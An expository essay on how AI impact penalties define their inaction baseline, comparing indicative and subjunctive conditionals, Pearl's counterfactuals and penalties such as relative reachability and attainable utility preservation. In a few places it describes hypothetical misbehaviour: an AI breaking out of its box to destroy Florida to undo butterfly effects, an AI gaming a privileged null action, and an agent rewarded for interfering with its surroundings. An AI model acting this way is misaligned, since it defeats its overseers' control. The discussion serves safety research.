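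The formula has some weaknesses as written. With billions of variables, each list of values may be extremely improbable with or without the AI. Suppose a thousand lists are equally likely without the AI, and a thousand entirely different lists are equally likely with it. The AI has changed the world completely, but *R* is only 0.001, because no single list's probability has changed by more than that. Adding up the differences would reveal the change, and Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work. They also want the penalty to be unbounded, so that a large gain on the task can't offset a large impact. This *R* can never exceed 1, so μ has to prevent that.

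A standard way to compare whole distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The divergence of *P* from *Q* is infinite if *P* gives positive probability to something that *Q* rules out. *P(·|¬X)* gives all its probability to worlds where the signal failed, and *P(·|X)* gives those worlds none, so the divergence between them is infinite however little the AI does. Coarse-graining doesn't always help. If the robot is sure to break the vase, a whole vase has a probability of 0.9 given *¬X* and zero given *X*, so the divergence of *P(·|¬X)* from *P(·|X)* is again infinite. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that a bounded measure of divergence might work instead, but leave open which one.

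They also consider penalties that treat *X* as information. One measures how much learning *X* rather than *¬X* would change the expected value of any of a large set of utility functions. Another is based on how much data about the future an ideal reasoner would need to tell whether the AI had been on. They compare this to asking whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London. If nobody today can tell, that person's impact was very low. The less data the reasoner needs, the larger the AI's impact, so the penalty has to rise as the amount of data falls. These measures suit an indicative reading because they concern what the AI's having been on would be evidence for.

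### Allowing the intended effect

The vase calculation left out the position of the box that the robot is supposed to move. Suppose the designers add it as a variable. With the robot off, the box stays put and the vase is whole with probability 0.9. On the straight path, the box ends up across the room and the vase broken, which was impossible with the robot off, so *R* is 1. On the detour, the most likely result is a moved box and a whole vase, which was also impossible, so *R* is 0.9. The detour now beats the straight path only if μ is above 20. But once μ is above about 4.4, the detour scores less than the zero that the robot gets for standing still, so no value of μ makes the robot take the detour.

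Armstrong and Levinstein foresee this sort of difficulty and suggest excluding the intended effect by conditioning on it. If the AI's intended effect is to send a message, *O*, the penalty compares *P(V|X, O)* with *P(V|¬X, O)*, so the AI is penalized for everything it changes except the message. This comparison requires *O* to be possible when the AI is off, so a backup system sends a random message then. If the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, the backup picks one at random and has a one in a thousand chance of picking the best performer. In the robot example, a person might occasionally carry the box across when the robot is off. If the cat is equally dangerous in that case, *R* goes back to 0.9 for the straight path and 0 for the detour.

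As in the indicative conditional about Oswald, we keep the known result and revise our view of what produced it. If the AI was off and the message was still *O*, the backup must have sent it. Keeping the known result would excuse the robot in the vase example. In the message example, the designers do want to excuse the AI, although Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message itself may still be dangerous.

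### Where the random switch came from

Armstrong had used random events in earlier designs. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) considers an AI that people have wired to explosives in case it turns against them. Armstrong adjusts the AI's utility function so that it is indifferent to whether a random event sets off the explosives, so it has no reason to interfere with the detonator. An early post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, applies the idea to an AI that answers questions. Its answers pass through a quantum process that has a tiny chance of erasing them before anyone reads them.

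The switch became a baseline for impact in Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012). A "master" AI has a single action, writing the source code of a "disciple" AI that will go out into the world. The code travels down a wire and arrives intact if a random event *X* equals 1, but is erased if *X* equals 0. Armstrong replaces the question "what if the disciple AI were not created" with "what if X=0". The AI would still have to identify *X* in its model of the world, but he considers this much simpler than the problems with other approaches to counterfactuals. The original question is subjunctive, but the calculation compares two probability distributions over future worlds, one assuming *X* = 1 and the other *X* = 0. A 2013 sequel, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, gives the two outcomes equal probability. In the later paper with Levinstein, the signal switches on the AI itself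 and almost always gets through.

### When inaction has probability zero

The indicative baseline is undefined if the AI is certain to come on. The formula for *P(·|¬X)* divides by *P(¬X)*, so the result is zero divided by zero. This leaves the designer with no baseline, whereas a material conditional with a false antecedent permits every baseline. The designer could stipulate that every undefined conditional probability equals 1, but then "whole" and "broken" would both be certain given inaction, and every baseline would be permitted, as with the material conditional.

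For ordinary indicatives this restriction seems natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who are sure Ann is in Paris have no use for thoughts that begin "If Ann is not in Paris", although they can still think about what would have happened if she had not been there. It also asks whether there could be a conditional thought that begins "If I don't exist now". An AI considering the world in which it was never turned on is in a similar position, since it can only do so while running.

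The gas therefore solves only part of the problem. It gives *¬X* a positive probability before the signal is sent, but an AI that learns it is on and updates fully on that fact will give *¬X* a probability of zero. Lewis points out that no later conditionalising can raise a probability from zero. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by using a prior distribution that doesn't yet include the information that the AI is on. The master AI of 2012 avoids it by reasoning before *X* happens.

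A truly random switch is also safer than one that only seems uncertain. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong notes that the AI might work out in advance that *X* = 0 is impossible, and would then have to divide zero by zero. He recommends a quantum measurement, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment, so that the probability stays fixed.

The switch works once, when the AI starts, so it supports an inaction baseline. For a stepwise inaction baseline, a designer could add a random switch at every step that occasionally replaces the agent's chosen action with the null action. The agent would waste a few steps, but inaction would always have a nonzero probability.

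### Evidence and causal consequences

Armstrong and Levinstein say in a footnote that subjunctive suppositions may be better for a designer interested in "*X*'s expected causal consequences and not in its evidential impact". They use conditional probability instead "for the sake of simplicity", but most designers who want an impact penalty care about the causal consequences.

In their own set-up, however, the simplification should do no harm, because the gas blocks the signal at random. To see why, let *c* stand for the circumstances already in place before the signal is sent, such as the weather, whether the power is on and whether there is a cat. Conditioning on *¬X* gives

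$$P(V \mid \neg X) = \sum_c P(V \mid \neg X, c)\, P(c \mid \neg X)$$

The causal alternative is an intervention, written *do(¬X)*, in which we imagine blocking the signal from outside and leaving everything before it as it was:

$$P(V \mid do(\neg X)) = \sum_c P(V \mid \neg X, c)\, P(c)$$

The only difference is that the first formula has *P(c|¬X)* where the second has *P(c)*. If the gas acts independently of the earlier circumstances, a blocked signal is no evidence about them, so the two probabilities are equal and the formulas agree. If a power cut could also block the signal, the formulas would differ, because *¬X* would be evidence that the power was off. Independence isn't guaranteed when an agent decides for itself when to do nothing either, since its reasons for staying idle may also affect the vase.

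Independence doesn't guarantee that *¬X* describes the world the designer has in mind. In another footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if the AI fails to start, people will probably doubt their probability estimates and try to turn it on again. Armstrong's *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* describes a similar problem with AIs whose goals people try to change. In the rare world where the attempt fails at random, people try again, try to shut the AI down, or panic because something so improbable has happened. Replacing conditioning with intervention wouldn't remove the problem, because people would react the same way to a blocked signal whatever had blocked it.

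## What does a baseline built on subjunctive conditionals compare?

A subjunctive baseline is what would have happened if the robot had stood still. We can imagine the robot standing still even if we were certain that it would move, so this baseline doesn't need a switch that might fail. Philosophers usually explain this kind of supposition with possible worlds, while the computer scientist Judea Pearl explains it with causal models. Most impact penalties calculate their baselines in a way that resembles part of Pearl's method.

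### The closest world in which the agent did nothing

The most popular philosophical account of subjunctive conditionals goes back to Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be, and treats some as closer to the actual world than others. "If *A* had been so, *B* would have been so" is true if *B* holds in all the closest worlds where *A* holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asking what would have happened if someone had dropped a glass. We consider worlds that differ from ours only as much as dropping the glass requires, and ignore worlds where a wizard has made it indestructible.

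This reading resolves Goodman's butter example. Nobody heated the butter, so we look at the closest worlds where somebody did. The butter melts in those worlds, so "it would have melted" is true and "it would not have melted" is false. Now suppose the robot has broken a vase that nothing else threatened. In the closest worlds where the robot stood still, the vase is whole, so "If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have been broken" is false, although the truth table would make it true. If the robot actually stood still, the closest such world is the actual one, so the penalty is zero.

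A subjunctive conditional is vacuously true only if its antecedent is true in no possible world, so a merely false antecedent is not enough. An ordinary robot could have stood still, but an agent whose program rules out standing still may be a harder case.

The account still needs a definition of which worlds are close. Lewis first relied on our everyday sense of overall similarity, but Kit Fine raised a counterexample in 1975. Suppose Richard Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles, and never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. Judging closeness by overall similarity would also give the wrong baseline for the vase. Because the robot broke the vase, a world where the robot stands still and the vase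 falls and breaks for some other reason matches later actual history better than a world where the vase survives. The baseline would then contain a broken vase, and the robot would receive no penalty.

In 1979, Lewis ranked the criteria for how close a possible world is to the actual one. The first priority is to avoid large violations of the laws of nature, the second is to match the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is to avoid small violations. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing. In the closest world where the robot stands still, history therefore matches ours until just before the robot moves. A tiny violation of law keeps it still, and events then follow the laws. The vase survives because breaking it would require another violation. A programmer who copies the state before the action, substitutes the null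 action and runs the physics forward is following nearly the same procedure.

Chance causes the same trouble here as it did for strict conditionals. If a cat may break the vase, the vase breaks in some of the closest worlds with an idle robot and survives in others. Lewis allows worlds to tie for closest, so neither result is what would have happened. Stalnaker's version always selects one closest world, but nothing about the robot or the cat determines which one. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, borrows Stalnaker's story about Tweedledee and Tweedledum, who argue over how a fair coin would have landed if someone hadn't run off with it before the toss. Hájek thinks both are wrong, because supposing that someone tossed the coin settles the chance of heads but not the result, even if that chance is 0.999999.

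Using the most probable state as the baseline can penalize an agent for changes it didn't cause. Hájek argues against treating the most probable outcome as the one that would happen. If a coin with a 0.999999 chance of heads *would* land heads on any given toss, it would land heads on every one of 100 million tosses, yet the chance of that is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Similarly, suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 vases, and each independently breaks with probability 0.01 if the robot is idle. The most probable state is the one with every vase whole, but its probability is only about 1 in 23,000. On average ten vases break, so a robot that touched nothing would usually be penalized for about ten vases it didn't break.

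The designer can put the chance in the consequent, as in "if the robot had done nothing, the vase would have had a 0.1 chance of breaking." Hájek's argument doesn't undermine this conditional, and it gives the designer a probability distribution to use as the baseline.

### Pearl's three steps

Pearl's approach replaces closeness with equations. In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out:

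$$X_i = f_i(\text{PA}_i, U_i)$$

Here $\text{PA}_i$ are the direct causes of $X_i$ that the model includes, and $U_i$ is the noise. In a simple model of the room, the vase breaks if the robot takes the straight path or if the cat jumps on the shelf. The cat's jump is the noise, with a probability of 0.1. To find out what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, given what did happen, we take three steps:

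1. Infer the noise from what happened.
2. Set the robot's action to the null action, whatever would normally have caused it to act.
3. Recompute the other variables, using the noise from step 1.

Suppose the robot took the detour and we find the vase broken. Only the cat could have broken it, so step 1 raises the probability of a jump from 0.1 to 1. Step 2 makes the robot idle, and in step 3 the vase breaks anyway. The robot made no difference, so the penalty is zero. Now suppose the robot took the straight path, which always breaks the vase. The broken vase is no evidence that the cat jumped, so the probability of a jump stays at 0.1, and in the baseline the vase is intact with probability 0.9.

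Skipping step 1 gives an ordinary intervention, *do(N)*, where *N* means that the agent does nothing. The baseline is then a whole vase with probability 0.9 in both cases. If the designer compared the broken vase after the detour with this baseline, the robot would receive a penalty of 0.9β for damage the cat caused. The designer can avoid this by comparing the baseline with the distribution that the detour produces, which also has a whole vase with probability 0.9.

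*Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) describes the three levels of Pearl's "ladder of causality": association, intervention and counterfactual. Conditional probabilities like Armstrong and Levinstein's belong to the level of association. *do(N)* is an intervention, and the three-step calculation is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, which is narrower than the one philosophers use. On the interventionist theory of meaning that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a subjunctive conditional is true if its consequent holds after an intervention makes its antecedent true. A baseline built on *do(N)* is therefore subjunctive even though it omits step 1.

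An example named after the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser shows what step 1 contributes. Someone invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" sounds true. Lewis admitted he did not know what to make of such cases, because his ranking gives little weight to particular facts such as the result of the toss. The three steps explain the judgement, because we can infer the coin's noise from the result, and betting wouldn't have changed that noise. Without step 1, the intervention gives only a 50% chance of winning.

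### Running the null action through a model

Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability and Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation, both deviation measures, use the null action in a similar way. Krakovna and colleagues describe the environment with a transition function *p(s′|s, a)*, the probability that the next state is *s′* when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. To compute the inaction baseline, a program starts from the first state and applies the null action at every step up to the present. To compute the stepwise baseline, it starts from the previous state and applies the null action once.

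The transition probability *p(s′|s, a)* is part of the description of the environment, and it has a value for every state and action, including actions the agent never takes. Despite the vertical bar, it isn't calculated by dividing one probability by another, as Adams's conditional probabilities are. In the room without a cat, it gives a broken vase for the straight path and a whole vase for the detour and the null action. To find the stepwise baseline after the robot has taken the straight path, the program uses the value for the null action, without checking whether "the agent did nothing" is true. The calculation contains no material conditionals, so none can be vacuously true.

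The program then has to compare two states. Relative reachability measures the average loss of access to other states:

$$\text{deviation} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{0,\; R(b; x_k) - R(c; x_k)\}$$

Here *c* is the actual state, *b* is the baseline state, and $x_1$ to $x_K$ are all the states that the environment can be in. *R(x; y)* measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *y*. In the simplest version, it is the probability of ever reaching *y* under the best possible policy. Suppose the room has four states, because the robot can be on either side and the vase can be whole or broken. The robot can reach all four states while the vase is whole, but only two once it is broken, so breaking the vase gives a deviation of 0.5. If the robot takes the detour, the deviation is 0, because it can always walk back. If the vase had also broken in the baseline, the deviation would be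 0 for the straight path too.

Attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of *n* auxiliary rewards. In the form that Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, restate, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \right|$$

$Q_i(s, a)$ is the total that the agent could expect from the *i*th auxiliary reward if it took action *a* now and then pursued that reward as well as possible. For example, one auxiliary reward might be for keeping the vase whole and another for reaching the door. After the null action, the agent could expect 10 from the first and 8 from the second. A step that breaks the vase and brings the agent nearer the door changes these values to 0 and 9, so the penalty is 10 + 1 = 11. If the step spares the vase, the penalty is only 1. Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by a scale,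 such as the sum of the values after the null action, which is 18 here.

Some effects take time to appear. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step in both the actual state and the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues therefore continue from both states with null actions. The vase eventually breaks in the future that follows from the actual state, but not in the one that follows from the baseline. The penalty compares what would happen if the agent stopped now with what would have happened if it had stopped one step earlier.

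### Penalties from 2025 and 2026

More recent penalties keep this pattern but differ in where they get the values for the null action. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a simulator that takes the current state, an assistant's action and a human's reply, and returns the next state. The assistant can act, wait for the human or switch off. It can't take the null action, which appears only inside the penalty. Because "the assistant took the null action" is always false, a baseline made of material conditionals would permit every state, and one made of conditional probabilities would require dividing by zero, but the simulator still returns a next state for the null action.

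In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an agent moves around a grid, where it may smash water vats. It uses its own experience, not a separate simulator, to learn the value of each action under randomly generated rewards. The penalty is the average of |min(0, *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) − *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, ∅))|, which counts losses but not gains. The agent can learn about the null action, ∅, because it sometimes picks actions at random during training.

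Their learning rule replaces an old estimate only if the new one is higher, which would skew the baseline in a less predictable environment. If a cat occasionally knocked over a vat while the agent was idle, the value for the null action would still come from the luckiest run, so the baseline would reflect the best result of inaction rather than the average.

Overman and Bayati's own penalty applies to language-model agents, for which nobody can write down a full transition function. They replace the expected totals with scores from a set of overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple rules:

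$$\Delta(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| q_i(s, a) - q_i(s, a_0) \right|$$

The baseline action $a_0$ might be doing nothing or deferring to someone else. Suppose a coding agent proposes deleting a test file. One overseer rates how well an action stays within the task and gives the deletion 0.2 and deferring 1.0. Another checks coding conventions and gives them 0.7 and 0.9. The penalty is the sum of the differences, 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Whether this comparison involves a counterfactual depends on how the overseers score actions. If an overseer forecasts what would happen after each action, its scores contain an implicit subjunctive baseline. If it only judges how cautious an action looks, the penalty compares two actions without describing a baseline state.

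Marklund and colleagues mention a related idea from Kosoy (2021), who suggests comparing an agent with one that always delegates to a human. Both proposals compare the agent's behavior with handing over control rather than with the agent being absent.

A penalty can also apply directly to a specified harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents grant favours that can damage an absent team's work. Penalising harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. This shows that a side-effect penalty can change how language-model agents behave, but it is weak evidence about baselines because the designers had already decided which effects were bad.

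### Counterfactual harm

All three of Pearl's steps appear in a neighbouring proposal. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common philosophical definition, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They compare the action with a default, such as a placebo or standard medical practice. Leaving out background variables, the harm caused by action *a* when the outcome is *y* is

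$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\, \max\{0,\, U(y^*) - U(y)\}$$

$Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that would have occurred under the default action, and *U* is how good an outcome is for the person affected. The probability depends on *y* because the calculation starts by inferring the noise from the actual outcome. A harm-averse agent maximises *U − λh*, which has the same form as a reward with an impact penalty.

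They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80%, so a penalty that compares survival rates with the untreated rate of 50% can't tell them apart. The difference lies in who dies:

| | Died, would have lived untreated | Died, would have died untreated |
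|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 for this reason.

The extra information depends on an assumption that a trial cannot test. A trial can show that 50% of untreated patients and 20% of patients on treatment 2 die, but no patient is both treated and untreated. The figure of 0.1 assumes that treatment 2 kills patients regardless of how their disease would have developed. With the same death rates, the harm would be 0 if the treatment killed only patients who were going to die anyway, and 0.2 if it killed only those who would have recovered.

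Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, make the same point about agents that act over many steps. Several causal models can agree on every transition probability and still give different counterfactuals. In one simulated case of failed sepsis treatment, they estimate an 82% probability that the treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden an AI assistant's recommendation at step 10. To get a single answer, they have to add an assumption about how the noise affects the outcome. A designer who uses only *do(N)* needs the transition probabilities but not that assumption.

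In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) apply the three steps to ask what a language-model agent would have done in another situation. In their example, an agent in a text game picks option 2, which is to hide from a bear. In a second scene, option 2 is to face a lion. Inferring noise for the symbol "2" makes this reckless choice more likely. They therefore infer noise for the meaning of the original choice, here whether it was cautious. This gives a counterfactual about the agent's behaviour, whereas an impact penalty needs one about the agent's surroundings.

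### One history or a distribution

Two distinctions are easy to confuse here. One is between supposing inaction as a fact and supposing it as a change to the world. The other is between comparing single histories and comparing probability distributions. A designer can combine them in any way:

| | Single history | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Indicative | The record of a day when the switch happened to fail | Probabilities given that the switch failed |
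| Subjunctive | One simulated run with the null action | Probabilities under *do(N)* |

An example with a coin shows why the columns matter. Suppose a fair coin is spinning on a table while the robot crosses the room. The robot stirs the air, which makes the result independent of how the coin would have landed if the robot had stood still. The actual and idle histories then differ half the time, but the probability of heads is one half in both, so the distributions are identical.

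Now put several such coins in the room, and let *d* be the number of objects whose condition differs from the baseline. As before, the straight path scores 6 and breaks the vase, the detour scores 4 and spares it, and standing still scores 0. With *n* coins, comparing single histories gives these expected scores:

- straight path: 6 − β − *n*β/2
- detour: 4 − *n*β/2
- standing still: 0

The detour beats the straight path if β is above 2, and it beats standing still if β is below 8/*n*. With one coin, any β between 2 and 8 makes the robot take the detour. With four or more coins, no β meets both conditions, and the robot either breaks the vase or stands still. If the penalty instead compares the probability of each object's condition, the coins add nothing to the penalty, and any β above 2 makes the robot take the detour.

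The designer needs a distribution for the actual outcome as well as for the baseline. In the cat example, without the coins, the cat breaks the vase one time in ten. Suppose the designer measures how far the state that actually results deviates from each possible baseline state, and takes the average. If the robot leaves the cat alone, the expected deviation is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it shuts the cat out, the vase is certainly whole and the deviation falls to 0.1, so the robot would be rewarded for interfering with the cat. Working out both distributions first and then comparing them avoids this. Attainable utility preservation does something similar, since $Q_i(s, a)$ and $Q_i(s, \varnothing)$ are already averages over possible outcomes.

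Counterfactual harm has the coin's problem in a more serious form. Suppose a patient has an even chance of surviving the night, and a robot walking down the corridor disturbs things enough to randomize the outcome again. With probability one quarter, the patient dies but would have lived if the robot had stood still. The expected harm is 0.25, although the walk didn't change the patient's chances. Some patients given Treatment 2 also die who would have lived without it, and we do want to count those deaths as harm.

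### The butterfly effect

AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had an early argument about this in the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Yudkowsky objected that tiny disturbances grow into large ones, so an AI with a penalty on impact would have to deploy nanotechnology on a huge scale to cancel these butterfly effects and push the world back towards the path it would have taken without the AI. In his example, an AI answers "yes" to someone's question, and the sight of the answer makes the person sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI works this out, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

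Christiano replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. Moving some electrons around may change where hurricanes occur, but it hardly changes the AI's probability that one will hit Florida. The post had already specified that the AI estimates the probability of an outcome with the disciple AI, estimates it again without it, and then takes the difference. If the AI estimated the difference between the two futures directly, it would expect a large difference, because it could predict that hurricanes would move but not where.

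To make this precise, Christiano suggested thinking of the hurricane as the "exclusive or" of a million small events, meaning that it happens if an odd number of them happen. Changing any one event always changes the result. But suppose the AI has a probability $p_i$ for each of the other events. Learning about one event changes the probability of a hurricane by

$$\prod_i |1 - 2p_i|$$

If even one of the other events is a fair coin toss, its factor is zero, so the whole product is zero. If there are only 1,000 other events and the AI is 99% sure about each, the product is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion.

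The commenter wedrifid objected that in Yudkowsky's story the sneeze really does prevent the hurricane, and that the "background probability" only reflects ignorance. This is true of the two histories, but it isn't an objection to a penalty that compares probabilities. In wedrifid's other, stronger example, the AI answers a mathematical question and can foresee that the answer will lead researchers to a new energy technology. Yudkowsky agreed that a single predictable effect like this is enough to revive the problem. Here the probabilities do differ, so the AI may have a reason to cancel the effect, whichever conditional defines the baseline.

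Christiano doubted that an impact penalty could permit much useful work, and said he had argued for so long only because electron shuffling didn't seem to be the difficulty. He defined the baseline with a switch controlled by a quantum measurement, while Yudkowsky meant the butterfly objection to apply to any definition of the world without the AI. Yudkowsky added that if the baseline were a privileged null action, the AI would always take that action and pursue its other goals through whatever still counted as doing nothing, such as the timing of its display. But their disagreement about hurricanes was over whether to compare the histories that follow or the AI's probabilities for them.

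### Probabilities instead of counterfactuals

Lindner and colleagues raise the same worry about later penalties. In a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a state very different from the baseline, so the penalty either stops the agent from acting at all or is so weak that the agent may cause real damage. They doubt that a coarser description of the world will solve this, because small disturbances can change even large-scale features such as the weather.

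Under the heading "Probabilities Instead of Counterfactuals as Baseline", a 2021 paper proposes comparing *p(s<sub>t</sub>|A)* with *p(s<sub>t</sub>|B)*, where *A* is the sequence of actions the agent took and *B* is the sequence the baseline prescribes. Both probabilities average over disturbances that don't come from the agent. According to the paper, there was no known working penalty based on this comparison at the time.

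The comparison should solve the problem with the coins, but it doesn't require giving up counterfactuals. The agent took *A*, so *p(s<sub>t</sub>|B)* concerns a sequence of actions that it didn't take. A designer can calculate it as an intervention:

$$P(s_t \mid do(B)) = \sum_u P(u)\, \mathbf{1}[f(B, u) = s_t]$$

The sum runs over all outside disturbances *u*, and *f(B, u)* is the state that results from *B* and *u*. The bracket is 1 if that state is *s<sub>t</sub>* and 0 otherwise. The formula for *A* is the same with *A* in place of *B*. Each disturbance keeps the probability it had at the start, because the calculation skips Pearl's first step. For the coin, both formulas give one half for heads. The baseline is still subjunctive, because it is what would happen if the agent did *B*.

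Pona and colleagues connect the two approaches by proving that, for agents' actions, averaging the counterfactual distributions over the noise's distribution before any observation gives the distribution under an intervention. Lindner and colleagues can therefore keep the subjunctive supposition and need to replace only the single history. They already formally define the inaction baseline as a distribution over states, produced by following the inaction policy from the start.

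The averaging helps only if some uncertainty remains. Lindner and colleagues point out that the incentive to do nothing grows as agents get better at predicting the details of what they cause. In a world without real randomness, an agent that knew the exact position of every air molecule would know how each coin was going to land. There would be only one *u* to sum over, and each distribution would shrink to a single history. They note that withholding that knowledge isn't attractive, because an agent needs to predict its side effects to avoid them. The designer could instead let the agent plan with everything it knows while calculating both sides of the penalty from a fixed, less detailed set of probabilities for *u*.

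## When do the indicative and subjunctive baselines give different penalties?

An inspector who finds the vase in pieces can safely say, "If the robot didn't break it, something else did." A baseline based on this indicative conditional contains a broken vase. That matches the actual vase, so there is no deviation and no penalty. The subjunctive conditional, "If the robot had done nothing, the vase would be whole," puts a whole vase in the baseline, so the robot receives a penalty of β.

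### The broken vase as evidence

Suppose, as before, that the robot is idle with probability 0.02 and that the cat breaks the vase one time in ten if the robot is idle. Suppose also that the robot always takes the straight path when it moves. Before the inspector looks, the probability of a broken vase given an idle robot is 0.1. Afterwards it is 1:

$$P(\text{broken} \mid N, \text{broken}) = 1$$

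The inspector still puts the probability that the robot was idle at only 0.002/0.982, or about 0.2%. This low probability doesn't affect the baseline, because supposing *N* discards every case in which the robot moved and leaves only cases in which the cat broke the vase.

The same thing happens with any other evidence about the outcome. If the designer conditions on the whole current state *s*, the baseline is also *s*, so the penalty is zero whatever the agent did, as it was for the material conditional when the baseline was the nearest permitted state. If only the robot could have broken the vase, conditioning on a broken vase and an idle robot means conditioning on an event with probability zero, so the baseline is undefined. An indicative baseline is useful only if the designer calculates the probabilities without evidence about the outcome.

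Adams's original sentences, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fit the vase example even better than the modern pair. They correspond to "if the robot didn't move, the vase is whole" and "if the robot hadn't moved, the vase would be whole". Anyone who sees the broken pieces must reject the indicative but can reasonably accept the subjunctive.

### Adams's account of the subjunctive

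Adams tried to explain the difference without giving "if" two meanings. He suggested that a subjunctive is an indicative in the "epistemic past tense", which means that we judge it by earlier beliefs. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, applies this to the Kennedy case. We go back to just before the shooting and ask how strongly we should have believed "If Oswald does not kill Kennedy, someone else will." We should have doubted it then, so we reject the subjunctive now. In symbols, the subjunctive is acceptable to the degree

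$$P_0(B \mid A)$$

where $P_0$ is the probability function from before we learned that *A* was false.

Edgington defends a version of this view in which the earlier probability is how confident it would have been right to be, whether or not anyone was that confident at the time. We can say that something was likely although nobody realised it, and we can even discuss the dinosaurs' chances of survival.

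In the vase example, the probabilities from before the robot moved give a 0.9 chance that the vase is whole if the robot is idle, so the robot that broke it receives a penalty of 0.9β. The inspector's probabilities from after the discovery give no penalty. Both calculations use conditional probability and differ only in when the probabilities were assigned.

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty conditions a prior distribution on the AI having stayed off. On Adams's account, a subjunctive expresses a prior conditioned on something we now know to be false. Whether the penalty's baseline counts as indicative or subjunctive therefore depends partly on one's theory of subjunctives.

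Adams's account needs a date for $P_0$, which ordinary English often doesn't supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If cats were able to talk, they would complain a lot," which we could judge only if we knew when it became settled that cats can't talk. In an impact penalty, the baseline sets the date. An inaction baseline uses the probabilities from just before the agent starts, and a stepwise baseline uses those from just before its last action.

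### Objections to the account

Leitgeb quotes a counterexample that Adams found to his own proposal. A metal box has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and a light that will come on if someone has pressed exactly one of them. The chance that someone pressed *a* is one in a thousand, and the chance that someone pressed *b* is independently one in a million. Before we see the light, "if *b* was pressed, the light will come on" has a probability of 0.999. Then the light comes on. Someone almost certainly pressed *a*, so we conclude that if *b* had been pressed, both buttons would have been down and the light would have stayed off. The earlier probability of 0.999 supports the opposite conclusion.

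The philosopher Brian Skyrms worked out a repair in detail. We use our present beliefs about what the world is like, but ask within each possible world what chance *B* would have given *A*:

$$\sum_w Cr(w)\, P_w(B \mid A)$$

*Cr(w)* is our present confidence that *w* is the actual world, and $P_w$ gives the chances in that world. Once the light is on, we are about 99.9% sure that only *a* was pressed, in which case pressing *b* as well would have kept the light off. The sum is therefore about 0.1%, which matches our judgement.

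According to Leitgeb, Edgington doesn't accept the box as a counterexample. She replies that we should judge the earlier indicative as if we had also known something about the buttons. Leitgeb answers that this requires a systematic rule about which later information to include. In the box case we use what we have learned since, but in the Kennedy case we must ignore the fact that someone killed Kennedy.

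Edgington offers such a rule in her 2008 paper. In her example, her car breaks down on the way to the airport, and she tells the mechanic that if she had caught her plane, she would be halfway to Paris. The mechanic has just heard on the radio that the plane crashed, and replies that she would be dead. He seems to be right, although the crash was a rare chance event. Edgington therefore adds to the antecedent any later facts that affect the consequent but don't causally depend on whether the antecedent is true.

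In the vase example, this rule has the same effect as inferring the noise in Pearl's method. The robot is penalized for a vase it broke, but not for one the cat broke. To apply the rule, however, we need to know what causes what, and we can't learn that from conditional probabilities alone. Edgington accepts that every theory of subjunctives has to specify what we hold fixed.

Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, thinks the rule isn't quite right. Suppose the plane crashed because it was carrying too many people. If one more passenger had boarded, she would have made it even heavier, so we want to keep the crash even though it is not causally independent of whether she boards. A causal model needs no special rule for this case. We keep the weight of the other passengers, add hers and work out again whether the plane is too heavy.

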